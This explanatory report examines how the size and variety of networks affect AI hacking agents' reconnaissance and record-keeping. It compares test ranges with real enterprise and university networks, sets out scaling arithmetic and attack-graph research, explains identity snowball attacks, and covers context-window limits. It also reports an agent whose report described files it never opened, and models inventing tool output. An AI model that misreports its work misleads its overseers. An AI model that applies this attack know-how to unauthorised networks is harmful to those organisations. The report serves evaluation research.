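# How network size and variety affect AI attackers' reconnaissance and record-keeping

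## How do test ranges differ from enterprise networks, and how does an AI agent explore them?

An AI hacking agent is a program in which a language model plans an attack on a computer network and operates the tools that carry it out. Security teams run these agents against their own networks to find weaknesses before an intruder does, a practice called penetration testing. Criminals and state-backed groups have also begun to use them. To measure what the agents can do, researchers mostly use cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practising or testing attacks and defences.

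The ranges in published tests mostly hold between five and fifty machines. A large organisation runs thousands, of many makes and ages, and this difference affects how much we can learn from a score on a range. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models on such ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an Anthropic model of April 2026 finished a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. Whether it could do the same among 8,000 machines depends partly on how many of them it must look through and how well it keeps track of what it finds.

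### Hosts, services and trust

A host is any machine with an address on a network, such as a server, laptop, printer or embedded device. Administrators divide a network into subnets, which are groups of addresses that can usually reach one another directly. They place firewalls between subnets to pass some traffic and drop the rest. A common layout puts public web servers in an outer subnet (the "DMZ"), staff computers in another, and databases further in.

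A service is a program on a host that waits for connections from other machines, such as a web server, a database or a remote login. Its exact version matters because a flaw in one release may be fixed in the next. Reconnaissance is finding out which hosts exist, what they run and how they connect. Enumeration is the part of reconnaissance that lists hosts, services, accounts and permissions one by one.

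Credentials are the passwords, keys and similar secrets that let a person or program log in. Trust relationships, in which access to one host or account gives access to another, usually depend on them. Some are deliberate, as when Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts centrally, lets one login work on many machines, and others are accidental, as when somebody leaves a password in a file. Both kinds allow lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one compromised host to others in the same network.

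The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax had most of these elements. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Incalmo*, drawing on a congressional report. The attackers took over two public web servers through a software flaw that had been disclosed two months earlier. The flaw gave them access only to those servers, but on one of them they found a file of unencrypted credentials. They used these to get into database servers in a separate part of the network and copied consumer data from 48 databases.

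### The agent's loop and its partial view

Human testers work in a loop. According to Singer and colleagues, they decide on a task, execute it, update what they know and what they can access, and then decide again. An agent built on a language model follows the same loop in text, sending a probe, reading the output, updating its record and choosing the next step.

In one run on a replica of the Equifax network, the agent scanned from outside and found two web servers and the flaw in them. It took over the first server, but this gave it no way further into the network. It then took over the second, searched it and found the login file, which it needed before it could target the databases. It broke into the databases, copied the data to a web server it could reach from outside, and retrieved it from there.

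*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the record as the attacker's state *s*, the set of host-and-access pairs that the attacker currently holds. Each host has two possible pairs, one for ordinary access and one for administrator access. An attack step has four components: the access it requires, the network connections it requires, the access it adds if it works, and its estimated probability of success. A failed step leaves *s* unchanged.

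That definition is enough for planning a route, but the set *s* does not record failed attempts, so an agent in the middle of an attack may repeat them. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller state that also lists credentials and the services reachable from each foothold. A credential can seem useless for a long time, until the agent reaches the one host that accepts it. State tracking means keeping a correct and current record of what the agent has found, tried and gained.

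An agent can see only part of the network at any moment, mainly because of firewalls. A scan returns only the hosts that answer from where it starts, so the same scan run from the internet and from a captured web server gives two different lists. Singer and colleagues attribute an agent's failures in three of their test networks to this. Permissions limit the view further, since an ordinary account cannot read everything on a host. A scan from outside shows that a database exists, but not that its password is stored in a file two subnets away. The agent's record also goes out of date as machines restart and administrators make changes.

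Tung and colleagues gave their system, which designs attack scenarios for training exercises, a login to every machine. It listed the software on each one, then ran port scans from every host to every other host to map which connections the firewalls allowed. An attacker starts without this access and has to piece together the parts of the map it needs from inside the network, as it gains access to each machine.

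The model receives everything the agent reads as tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. In one log from Singer and colleagues, 108 commands in a 30-host network produced 157,760 characters of text, or about 54,000 tokens. More than 30,000 of those characters came from a single command that returned only file paths.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, put it at about a million tokens for recent models. Long runs process far more than that in total, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes range attacks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. A run that outgrows the window needs some form of context compaction, in which software replaces older text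 with a shorter version.

That software is part of the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold passes its commands to a real machine, returns the output and determines what stays in the model's context window. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARTEMIS, a scaffold that keeps a task list and notes. It splits long work into sessions, and between sessions it summarises progress, clears the context and resumes. A score on a range therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

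### What the test ranges contain

GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, is the smallest of the well-known multi-host ranges. A security practitioner built it for penetration testers to practise on. The project's description, *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, lists five virtual machines, three domains and two forests. A domain is a group of accounts and machines under one Active Directory database, and a forest is a set of domains that trust one another. All five machines run Windows Server 2016 or 2019.

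GOAD has only five hosts but many trust relationships. In *Game Of Active Directory v2*, its creator, mayfly277, describes a parent domain with a child domain, a separate forest for practising cross-forest attacks, and two database servers linked so that access to one can carry over to the other. Deng and colleagues consider it the closest approximation to a realistic enterprise among current benchmarks, and they note that a successful attack on it chains 5 to 10 steps. They are praising how its accounts and machines depend on one another, which doesn't show how much work it takes to search a large network.

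MHBench, which Singer and colleagues built to test their agent, is larger, with 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The researchers designed 10 of them by hand, using reports of real attacks and standard network shapes. One imitates the Equifax network, another is based on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, and several are simple geometric layouts such as a chain, in which each host holds the credentials to another.

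An algorithm generated the other 30. It creates two to four subnets, makes one the outer subnet, and connects subnets at random, with all traffic allowed across each connection. Each subnet has 7 to 15 hosts. The algorithm marks 30% of the hosts outside the outer subnet as goals, then creates an attack path to each goal and assigns a weakness to every step, such as a vulnerable web component, a plaintext password or a flaw that gives an ordinary account administrator privileges. A program confirms that every goal has a valid path.

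Host counts in MHBench can overstate how much an agent has to record. The largest network, the Equifax replica, has 50 hosts, but 48 of them are databases and one file contains the credentials to all 48, so an agent's record would need closer to three entries than 50. The generated networks vary more in how their hosts are connected, but their weaknesses also come from a shared set. Singer and colleagues report that an attack takes between 5 and 104 tasks, depending on the network. They do not give the total number of distinct weaknesses or list the hosts' operating systems.

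CIDeX 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise, was a large training event for human defenders that also became a test bed for agents. Tung and colleagues, who work for the Singapore Armed Forces, describe its IT segment as 46 hosts in four compartments. One faces outward, and the others hold internal servers, ordinary users' machines and administrators' machines. The segment has 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows client machines and 5 network appliances. It is arguably the most office-like of the three, though nearly two-thirds of its hosts are the same kind of machine.

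Other ranges are designed for variety. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a 15-machine range called Dante that mixes Linux, Windows and FreeBSD. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight ranges, each with 15 to 23 hosts in three to seven subnets. Of the 156 hosts in total, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Many tests leave out this feature of real networks, where most machines do not help an attacker advance.

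RangeBench, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, has the longest list of planted flaws. Its 1,148 networks draw on 213 vulnerable systems from 113 products, but each network contains just three of these systems, one per layer. The rest of the network is background, which comes in four sizes, so the same attack path appears among roughly 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible hosts. An agent that works through the whole benchmark meets a great deal of variety, but it sees little of this variety in any one run.

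Many ranges also give the agent some information about the network in advance. RangeBench has one setting in which the agent gets only an entry address and an objective, a second that adds the network's layout, and a third that adds the target services, their known flaws and the credentials required. AgentCyberRange has a similar series of settings. In the setting that provides the most information, much of the reconnaissance is done before the agent starts, so the score mainly reflects how well the agent handles exploitation.

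### Real networks on record

Published figures for real networks are scarcer. Lin and colleagues tested AI agents and human professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university, with the university's consent. The permitted scope was about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, 7 of them open to the public internet and 5 reachable only through the university's private remote-access system. Most hosts ran Unix-type systems. The networks also had internet-connected devices, embedded systems and a few Windows machines.

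That mix is almost the reverse of CIDeX, where 37 of the 46 hosts run Windows, and it has little in common with GOAD. A computer science department's proportions can't be assumed to be typical of other organizations, such as banks. But the contrast shows that "enterprise network" covers very different populations of machines, and that experience with one may be of limited use in another.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has released activity logs from its internal corporate network. *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* covers 58 consecutive days and includes 12,425 users, 17,684 computers and 62,974 processes (running programs) on Windows machines. *User-Computer Authentication Associations in Time* covers nine months of successful logins and includes 11,362 users and 22,284 computers. The computer totals include every machine that appeared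 in the logs at any point, so the number present on a given day was probably lower.

| Network | Hosts | Divisions | Operating systems | Published figures on weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD | 5 | 3 domains in 2 forests | Windows Server 2016 and 2019 | Attacks chain 5–10 steps |
| MHBench (each of 40 networks) | 22–50 | 1–4 subnets | Not listed | 5–104 attack tasks per network |
| CIDeX 2025, IT segment | 46 | 4 compartments | Mostly Windows, some Linux, network appliances | Two attack paths written for the exercise |
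| University network | About 8,000 | 12 subnets | Mostly Unix-type, embedded and other devices, few Windows | 49 distinct ones found by ten professionals |
| Los Alamos, 58-day logs | 17,684 computers | Not published | Windows in the host logs | Not published |

The university network has about 160 times as many hosts as the largest MHBench network and 1,600 times as many as GOAD. The number of subnets differs much less, 12 against 4. The university's subnets average about 670 hosts each, while a generated MHBench subnet has at most 15. An agent that breaks into a new subnet on a range has perhaps a dozen machines to examine. In the university network it could have several hundred, although the university requires firewalls on the hosts themselves, which may hide some hosts or their services from a scan.

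Weaknesses are harder to compare because people count them in different ways. Ten people found 49 at the university in a limited time, so the true number is at least that. Still, this suggests a much lower density than on a range. GOAD's makers warn that their lab is "extremely vulnerable", and in one MHBench design every host can be taken over remotely. The university, by contrast, scans for vulnerabilities monthly and sets deadlines for fixing them. A range's builders also make sure there is a way in, whereas Deng and colleagues point out that a real system may have no exploitable flaw.

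### Why ranges stay small

Money and skilled labour constrain how test ranges are built. The cheap way to build one is with containers, lightweight packages that share one operating system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that his team moved away from containers because networks made of them tend to be flat, with every machine visible to every other, and almost always run Linux. To include Windows machines, realistic firewalls and working defensive monitoring, the team needed full virtual machines, each with its own operating system, running on dedicated servers. Ghanem also suggested that few good ranges exist because the people who know how to build them are busy defending the real systems that the ranges would imitate, which he thought was probably the right use of their time.

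Labour figures support his point. For CIDeX 2025, Tung and colleagues estimated that crafting two attack paths for a three-day scenario took up to 30 person-months. Liu and colleagues needed six senior experts for their benchmark. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, cites the high cost of building and maintaining multi-host networks and concludes that existing ones are too small and simple to support conclusions about large enterprises.

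Jiang and colleagues use a program to build their ranges, and it takes an average of 16 minutes to set up each one and make a first attempt at attacking it. But of 1,840 networks whose designs looked sound, only 1,148 had an attack path that worked from end to end. In a closer look at 200 candidates, 190 started up correctly, and the checking agent completed the attack on 89 at the first try and on 31 more after guided retries. Flaws that can be exploited separately often stop working once they share a network, for instance because a firewall blocks a connection that the attack needs, so the whole attack has to be carried out to confirm that it works.

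Adding hundreds of identical background hosts to such a range would easily raise the host count but do little for variety. Ghanem raised the related problem that generated ranges rarely have the connecting clues of a real organisation, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is built.

A simulated network needs less computing power than an emulated one because it only calculates the result of each action, while an emulated network runs real software on virtual machines. CyberWheel, a simulator for training automated defenders, can represent more than 100,000 hosts. *Trident* (2026), a study of attacks on such defenders, used it with only 15, because the aim was to check the study's method in a second environment, and left network size for later work. Simulation has a more basic problem for testing agents built on language models. Much of their work is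 reading the long, untidy output of real tools, and a simulator that returns short, clean results removes the burden that a large network would impose.

Tests also have to be repeatable. An attack changes the network, so every trial needs a fresh copy. Every result also needs several trials, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing 9 systems with 10 models on 40 networks, 5 times each, would take 18,000 trials. At up to 75 minutes and $15 a trial, this comes to $270,000 and 937 days if the trials run one after another. They tested a selection instead. Trials on larger networks would presumably take longer, so researchers could run fewer of them.

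A live network cannot be reset in this way. At the university, a researcher watched the agents at all times, and an IT staff member monitored the network for trouble, since large scans can slow or disable services that people depend on. The university also fixed vulnerabilities as testers reported them, so later testers may have faced a slightly different network than earlier testers did.

The last constraint is secrecy. Singer and colleagues say MHBench is limited because enterprises treat the details of their networks as sensitive and little is public, so they built the benchmark as best they could from reports and reference designs. Commercial penetration tests would be a natural source of better information, but their reports are confidential. Los Alamos National Laboratory is unusual in having released data on this scale. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), which introduced the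 laboratory's third release, remarks that organisations generally have little motivation to overcome the obstacles to doing so. The laboratory replaced the identifying details in that release to protect its working systems, and for the 58-day logs it withheld even the dates. The remaining data show who logged in where and which machines exchanged traffic, but not the patch levels and firewall rules needed to build a copy of the network.

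## How fast does reconnaissance grow with the number of machines?

A network of 8,000 hosts, like the one at the university, has 200 times as many machines as a range of 40. Some of the work of exploring it grows 200-fold, but other parts grow 40,000-fold or more. This growth matters less for a scanner, which can send millions of probes with little computation, than for a language model, which has to process every token it receives.

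### Four rates of growth

A port is a number that identifies one service on a host, and a probe is a message to one port to see whether anything answers. If an agent checks *P* ports on each of *H* hosts and repeats the scan from *V* positions in the network, it sends *H* × *P* × *V* probes. The position matters because firewalls make the answers differ from place to place. If *P* and *V* stay fixed, doubling the number of hosts doubles the number of probes.

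The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of hosts. Any host might be able to reach any other, and a firewall may allow traffic in one direction but block it in the other, so a network of *H* hosts has *H* × (*H* − 1) possible connections.

Credential checks fall in between. A password found on one machine may work on any other, so *C* credentials and *H* hosts give *C* × *H* possible checks. With a fixed number of credentials, the number of checks grows in proportion to *H*. But larger networks also have more accounts, and if *C* rises in proportion to *H*, the number of checks grows with the square of *H*.

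Attack paths, the sequences of steps from a foothold to a goal, multiply fastest. Suppose 40 hosts sit in four layers of ten, and every host can attack every host in the next layer. If each path uses one host per layer, there are 10⁴, or 10,000, paths. With 8,000 hosts in four layers of 2,000, there are 16 trillion.

The table compares the two sizes, assuming 1,000 ports per host, one probe per port, 300 tokens for the agent's record of each host, one credential for every ten hosts, and the four layers just described. Real networks will differ on all of these.

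| Quantity | 40 hosts | 8,000 hosts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes from one position | 40,000 | 8 million | 200 times |
| Probes from every subnet (4 and 12 positions) | 160,000 | 96 million | 600 times |
| Tokens in a full inventory | 12,000 | 2.4 million | 200 times |
| Credential checks | 160 | 6.4 million | 40,000 times |
| Ordered pairs of hosts | 1,560 | 63,992,000 | About 41,000 times |
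| Routes through four layers | 10,000 | 16 trillion | 1.6 billion times |

At 1,000 probes a second, a scan from one position takes 40 seconds on the small network and about 2.2 hours on the large one. Repeating it from every subnet takes under three minutes on the small network and nearly 27 hours on the large one. The number of ports scanned also greatly affects the time. A host has 65,535 ports for each of the main protocols, and checking all of them for one protocol on 8,000 hosts would take about six days at the same rate.

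The 300-token figure allows for an address, a name, an operating system and a short list of services. Raw tool output is longer. The 30-host log from Singer and colleagues has 54,000 tokens, an average of 1,800 per host, although it covers a whole attack attempt and not just an inventory. At that rate, 8,000 hosts would produce about 14 million tokens.

### What a scanner absorbs and what reaches the model

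Ordinary scanners can easily send this many probes. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source scanner that researchers and security companies use to survey the whole internet. The scanner can send 1.488 million probes a second on a common one-gigabit link, so the example's 8 million would take under six seconds. ZMap's *About the Project* gives a rate of almost 15 million a second on a ten-gigabit link. The example takes 2.2 hours because it assumes only 1,000 probes a second, which a tester might choose to avoid overloading the network.

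ZMap can work this fast partly because it stores very little, whereas an attacking agent has to store more. A formula determines the order in which ZMap visits addresses, so it needs no list of those it has already tried. To discard repeated answers, it keeps only the last million responses. It used to keep an exact record of every address that had answered, but Durumeric and colleagues calculated that doing this for every combination of address and port would take 35 terabytes of memory.

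A fast scan also leaves reconnaissance incomplete. Only 3% of HTTP web services on the internet run on port 80, the standard port, so a scan of a few familiar ports can miss most services. Devices between the scanner and its target also sometimes reply when no service exists, so a second tool has to connect to each port that answered and identify the service.

A scan that sends one probe to each host misses about 2.7% of web hosts on the internet. If the same rate held inside an organisation, the scan would miss about one host on a network of 40 and about 216 on a network of 8,000. Losses over short internal connections are probably lower. Wan and colleagues, cited by Durumeric and colleagues, recommend scanning from two or three different places for complete coverage, because two probes from the same place are often lost together.

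A program can also try one login on thousands of hosts without calling a model, although each attempt may appear in the organisation's logs.

The model's part of the work is to read the results and decide what to do with them. An inventory of 2.4 million tokens is more than twice the size of a million-token context window. Singer and colleagues' system, Incalmo, used an average of about 269,000 input tokens per attack with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Reading the large inventory once would take about nine times as many.

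Reading the inventory once would probably cost only about $6, judging by Singer and colleagues' most expensive experiment, which used 5.75 million input tokens and cost around $15. But a model processes its whole context again at each step, so anything the scaffold leaves in the context adds to the cost of every later decision.

No model could usefully read 64 million host pairs, but it shouldn't have to, because firewall rules mostly apply to whole subnets, and 12 subnets have only 132 ordered pairs. Hosts with similar roles also tend to communicate with the same machines. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) cites experiments on real networks in which grouping hosts by their connections produced as few as one group per hundred hosts. At that ratio, 8,000 hosts would form 80 groups, with 6,320 ordered pairs. However, a summary by group may omit the exceptions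 that attacks often depend on, such as the one office computer that still has an administrator's password on it.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps how an attacker can get from one foothold to another. Its nodes describe what the attacker has gained, and its edges are the steps between them. Since the late 1990s, security researchers have built programs to draw these graphs, mainly to help defenders find weaknesses that look minor separately but are serious in combination. Their experience is the best evidence on how the work of planning an attack grows with the size of the network.

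In the early programs, each node of the graph described the state of the entire network at one moment. If every host is either compromised or not, 40 hosts have 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. For 8,000 hosts, the number of states has 2,409 digits. An attacker could reach only some of these states, but the graphs still grew exponentially, so each additional host could multiply their size.

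Even for tiny networks, attack graphs were large and slow to build. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) reports that Sheyner and colleagues, in 2002, needed two hours to build the graph for five hosts and eight exploits, which had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried Sheyner's tool on 10 hosts with 5 vulnerabilities each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

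Faster computers have helped only to a limited extent. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, used a high-performance cluster to list the states of a 150-computer network. Only 20% of the computers had a vulnerability, but the graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges and took up 13.5 gigabytes. The job took 137 seconds on two cluster machines and longer on four, because the program spent more time merging the partial graphs.

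Much of this growth comes from repeating the same break-ins in different orders. If an attacker can break into each of ten machines independently of the others, it can do so in 3,628,800 orders, and a graph of network states contains each order as a separate path. The order usually makes no difference to what the attacker can do afterwards. Ammann and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that an attacker rarely has to give up access already gained. A program that assumes attackers keep their access can add each new privilege to a list and ignore the order of the steps.

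Ou and colleagues used logic to do this. Each node in their graph is a single fact, such as "the attacker controls the file server", and general rules connect the facts. Under one rule, an attacker who controls host A can reach host B if the network lets A connect to B. Under another, an attacker who can reach a service with a suitable flaw can take over its host. The program applies the rules until they produce no new facts. If there are two ways into the file server, the fact that the attacker controls it appears once, with a link to each cause.

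The size of the graph depends on the rule with the most possible combinations, which in Ou and colleagues' system is the rule about reaching host B from host A. With *N* hosts there are at most about *N*² ways to choose A and B, so the graph's size is O(*N*²), meaning it grows no faster than the square of the number of hosts. Building the graph would also take O(*N*²) time if table look-ups took the same time regardless of the table's size. The researchers used a simpler table whose look-ups slow down as it fills, so the construction stage of their program takes O(*N*² log *N*) time.

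In tests on fully connected networks, the worst case, processor time rose somewhat faster than the square of the number of hosts but more slowly than the cube. The tests covered networks of up to 1,000 hosts on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory, which the largest network nearly filled. At the measured rates, a fully connected network of 8,000 hosts would take between 64 and 512 times as long as one of 1,000, which is manageable on modern hardware. In a star-shaped network, where every machine could connect only to a central one, the number of facts about what the attacker could gain stayed the same regardless of the number of hosts.

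Later methods scaled better on typical networks. Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) designed a graph that grows almost in proportion to the number of hosts, and their program processed simulated networks of over 50,000 hosts in under four minutes. It also helped find a previously unknown configuration error on a working network of over 250 hosts. Li and Hale caution that logical graphs of large networks can still exceed the capacity of a single computer.

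A compact graph can still contain an enormous number of paths. When an earlier version of Ou and colleagues' software tried to list every separate path in a real network of 20 machines, the list grew exponentially. Palma and Angelini (2023), in *It Is Time To Steer*, could list all the paths for at most 20 hosts with 50 vulnerabilities each, and doing so took hundreds of hours.

They suggest sampling the paths instead. Their program takes random walks through the network and, after each round, measures how much the new paths have changed the overall estimates of likelihood and damage. The smaller the change, the more an analyst can rely on the partial results. Another version uses a simple learned model to direct the sampling towards the kind of path an analyst requests. After 250 rounds, about 11% of a full run, this version had typically found more than 95% of the matching paths, compared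 with 20% for undirected sampling.

An attacker needs only one working path, and finding one is far easier than listing them all. A search program can mark each node when it first reaches it, so the work grows with the number of links in the graph. Incalmo finds paths in ordinary software outside the language model. Singer and colleagues call this a simple brute-force search and consider it "sufficiently scalable for environments on the order of 100s of nodes". Their own networks had at most 50 hosts, so their claim about larger ones is a judgement they did not test. If the search became too slow at 8,000 hosts, an attacker could use the faster methods in the 2006 work.

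Most of these methods, however, start with the connections and vulnerabilities already listed. Incalmo's search uses only what the agent has found so far, so even a fast search may miss an existing path. On a large network, collecting this information is likely to be harder for an agent than searching it.

### Trust relationships in a very large organisation

Logins and administrator rights can link machines, as software flaws do. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped these logins and rights in a single large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. When a person logs in to a computer, it receives the means to act on that person's behalf elsewhere, and an attacker who controls the computer can use those means. If the person is an administrator on other machines, the attacker can probably take those over too, then use the accounts logged in there, and so on. *Heat-ray*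 calls this an identity snowball attack.

Their map had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are named sets of accounts that share permissions. Four kinds of link connected them:

- 130,796 links from a machine to an account that had logged in to it
- 3,695,878 links from an account to a group it belonged to
- 309,182 links from an account to a machine on which it had administrator rights
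- 380,320 links from a group to a machine on which its members had those rights

This organisation had about 4.5 million trust links, an average of only 13 for each machine, account or group. The machines alone form 39 billion ordered pairs, so the number of links was far below the square of the number of hosts. Blind credential checks would have been very wasteful, because only about one in 58,500 combinations of account and machine had a direct administrator right, although groups gave many accounts further rights.

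Although the links between machines were sparse, they still connected almost all of them. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login, and from 981 of them an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. That count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker who waits will eventually get their access. The researchers also tried an assumption that favours the defender, that access disappears immediately after each login. Even then, an attacker starting from a typical machine could reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days. For confidentiality, the researchers did not publish numbers above 1,000, so the true reach may have been much greater.

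A small number of links caused much of this. Most accounts had administrator rights on only a few machines, but a small number had them on very many, and some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. Heat-ray, the researchers' program, looks for small sets of links whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts, and suggests to an administrator that they be removed. The first round led to 78 changes, which reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 in 1,000 to 453. After ten rounds and 1,745 changes, the number was 41.

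Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation, and the data are almost twenty years old, so the 98% may not be typical of networks now. They expected many other organisations to be similarly exposed, because granting extra rights is often the easiest way to get administrative work done and few could see the combined effect of those rights.

The researchers could also see much more of the network than an attacker would. They used central login records and a scan of every machine's administrator list, from systems that had taken several person-years to build. An attacker on one machine sees the accounts in use there and has to work out where they have rights, for example from the organisation's directory or the machine's own connections. Because a few powerful accounts connect so much of the network, an agent could reach much of it after mapping only a small part, provided it recognised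 such an account when it found one.

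## What happens when the findings strain the model's context window?

An agent that finds a powerful account on one machine can exploit it later only if the model still has the record of it in its context window and uses it. On a large network, the scaffold may drop the record to make room for newer text, or the model may fail to use a record that is still there among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. A larger window delays the loss of old text, but it also lets more material accumulate around each useful fact.

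### Text that no longer fits

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) discuss a run of their own penetration-testing platform in which the final report did not match the evidence and described files that the agent had never opened. The software raised no error. The platform had run the whole job as one long session, and the early findings had left the model's context window by the time it wrote the report. The model could not detect the loss because nothing in its remaining input showed that those findings had existed.

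The researchers then worked out how soon this happens. Let *W* be the size of the window and *w* the fixed prefix, meaning the instructions and tool descriptions that stay in the window throughout. That leaves *W* − *w* tokens for findings. The job runs in phases, and phase *i* adds *d*ᵢ tokens of tool output and reasoning. If the scaffold removes the oldest text first, the record of phase *i* is still complete at phase *n* only when

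*d*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *d*ₙ ≤ *W* − *w*

Noumi and colleagues call the share of phases that meet this condition the retention fidelity, Φₙ. When every phase adds the same number of tokens, *d*, the window holds (*W* − *w*) ÷ *d* phases, rounded down. Φₙ stays at 1 until the number of phases, *n*, exceeds that limit, then falls towards zero as *n* grows. Changing the rule for what to drop would not help, since no rule can fit more word-for-word records into the same space.

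In one example, the context window holds 200,000 tokens, the prefix takes up 12,000 and each phase adds 28,000. That leaves 188,000 tokens for the phases, so only six full phases fit in a single session.

Suppose an agent with these figures scans a network of 12 subnets, one per phase. The first six records fit. The seventh brings the total to 196,000 tokens, which pushes out the start of the first. When the agent finishes, only the records for subnets 7 to 12 are complete in its context, and Φ₁₂ is 0.5. A password found in the second subnet is gone from the context by the end of the ninth, so the agent can't use it from context if the host that accepts it is in the tenth.

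Noumi and colleagues' curves are predictions from this formula, not measurements. Their figure of 28,000 tokens is also an estimate, and it is for testing web applications, where a phase might include a site crawl and a scanner's raw output. They left network scanning out of their platform's default setup, partly because scanning without permission can be illegal, so the 12-subnet case applies the formula to a task they did not study.

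For a large network, 28,000 tokens per subnet is almost certainly too low. The university's subnets averaged about 670 hosts, so each host would get about 42 tokens, barely enough for an address and a few port numbers. The table shows how many of 12 such subnets stay complete at 28,000 tokens per subnet and at the two rates used earlier, 300 tokens per host for a tidy inventory and 1,800 for raw output.

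| Tokens per subnet | Complete in a 200,000-token window | Complete in a 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 200,000 (300 per host) | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 1.2 million (1,800 per host) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A context window five times as large solves the problem for small phases but helps much less with big ones. In practice, a bigger window helped Noumi and colleagues less than they had expected, because the raw text from each phase grows with the size of the system under test. Shorter records let the same window cover much more, but they lose detail.

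Agents run out of context, at least on long tasks. *CyberFactory* (2026) tested agents on security tasks with and without context compaction. On tasks that took more than 40 tool calls, compaction reduced failures from exhausted context by 11.7 percentage points and raised the success rate by 8.5 points.

### Text that fits but is overlooked

Deng and colleagues measured how well models use their context as it fills up but before it overflows. They wrote 50 tasks based on a GOAD network. In each task, the model received a description of the attack so far, some accumulated tool output and one instruction, such as to find a service account's password in the earlier output and try to log in with it. Every task had one clearly correct response.

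They then padded each task with tool output and session histories from real GOAD runs to fill 10% of the context window, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, running every combination three times for a total of 4,050 trials.

Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full. It then fell roughly in a straight line, from 94% at 40% full to 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. In 42% of the failures beyond the 40% mark, the model did not use relevant information from earlier in the context. In another 31% it invented tool output, and in the remaining 27% it ran a plausible but wrong command. Invented output could be especially harmful to an agent, because it can stay in the record as a finding and misdirect later steps.

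Small losses in accuracy at each step add up over an attack. An attack that needs five steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, succeeds 73% of the time at 94% accuracy per step, 29% at 78% and 8% at 61%. Real agents can notice a failed login and try again, so the true decline is probably less steep.

Deng and colleagues expressed load as a share of the context window, but the three models had windows of 128,000, 200,000 and 1 million tokens. A 60% load was about 77,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 600,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Since the published accuracy figures combine the three models, we cannot tell whether the decline depends on the share of the window filled or on the amount of text. This weakness matters for large networks. A model with a million-token window should be reliable up to about 400,000 tokens if the decline depends on the share filled, but a larger window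 might not raise the limit at all if it depends on the amount of text.

The padding in this study was deliberate, but agents also produce plenty of it themselves. In the MHBench log of 108 commands described earlier, one listing of file paths took up roughly 10,000 of the 54,000 tokens. An agent that ran a similar listing on each of 100 captured machines would fill a million-token window with file paths alone.

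Singer and colleagues think contexts like this one probably make it harder for a model to keep to a high-level plan, but they did not measure the effect. Their log fills 27% of a 200,000-token window, which is below the load at which Deng and colleagues saw accuracy fall, so its length alone may have done little damage. They argue more convincingly that a lot of unrelated output may separate a clue found on one host from the point where it becomes useful on another.

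Weaker agents stop before their findings strain the context window. PentestGPT, an early system that recommends commands to a human tester, showed no sign of this problem in Singer and colleagues' trials because it gave up after at most six commands. More persistent agents produce longer records.

### Context sizes and long-context tests in 2026

The models in the context-load study date from 2024. Among current models, *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 256,000 for the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight GLM 5.2 have a million, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.05 million. The largest of these windows is hardly bigger than Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 2024. The main change is that more developers now offer a million tokens.

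The best models have become much better at finding a single stated fact in a long text. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, and five commercial ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored nearly perfectly on such recall tests at 512,000 tokens. An agent built on one of these five would probably be better than the 2024 models at retrieving a single password from old tool output.

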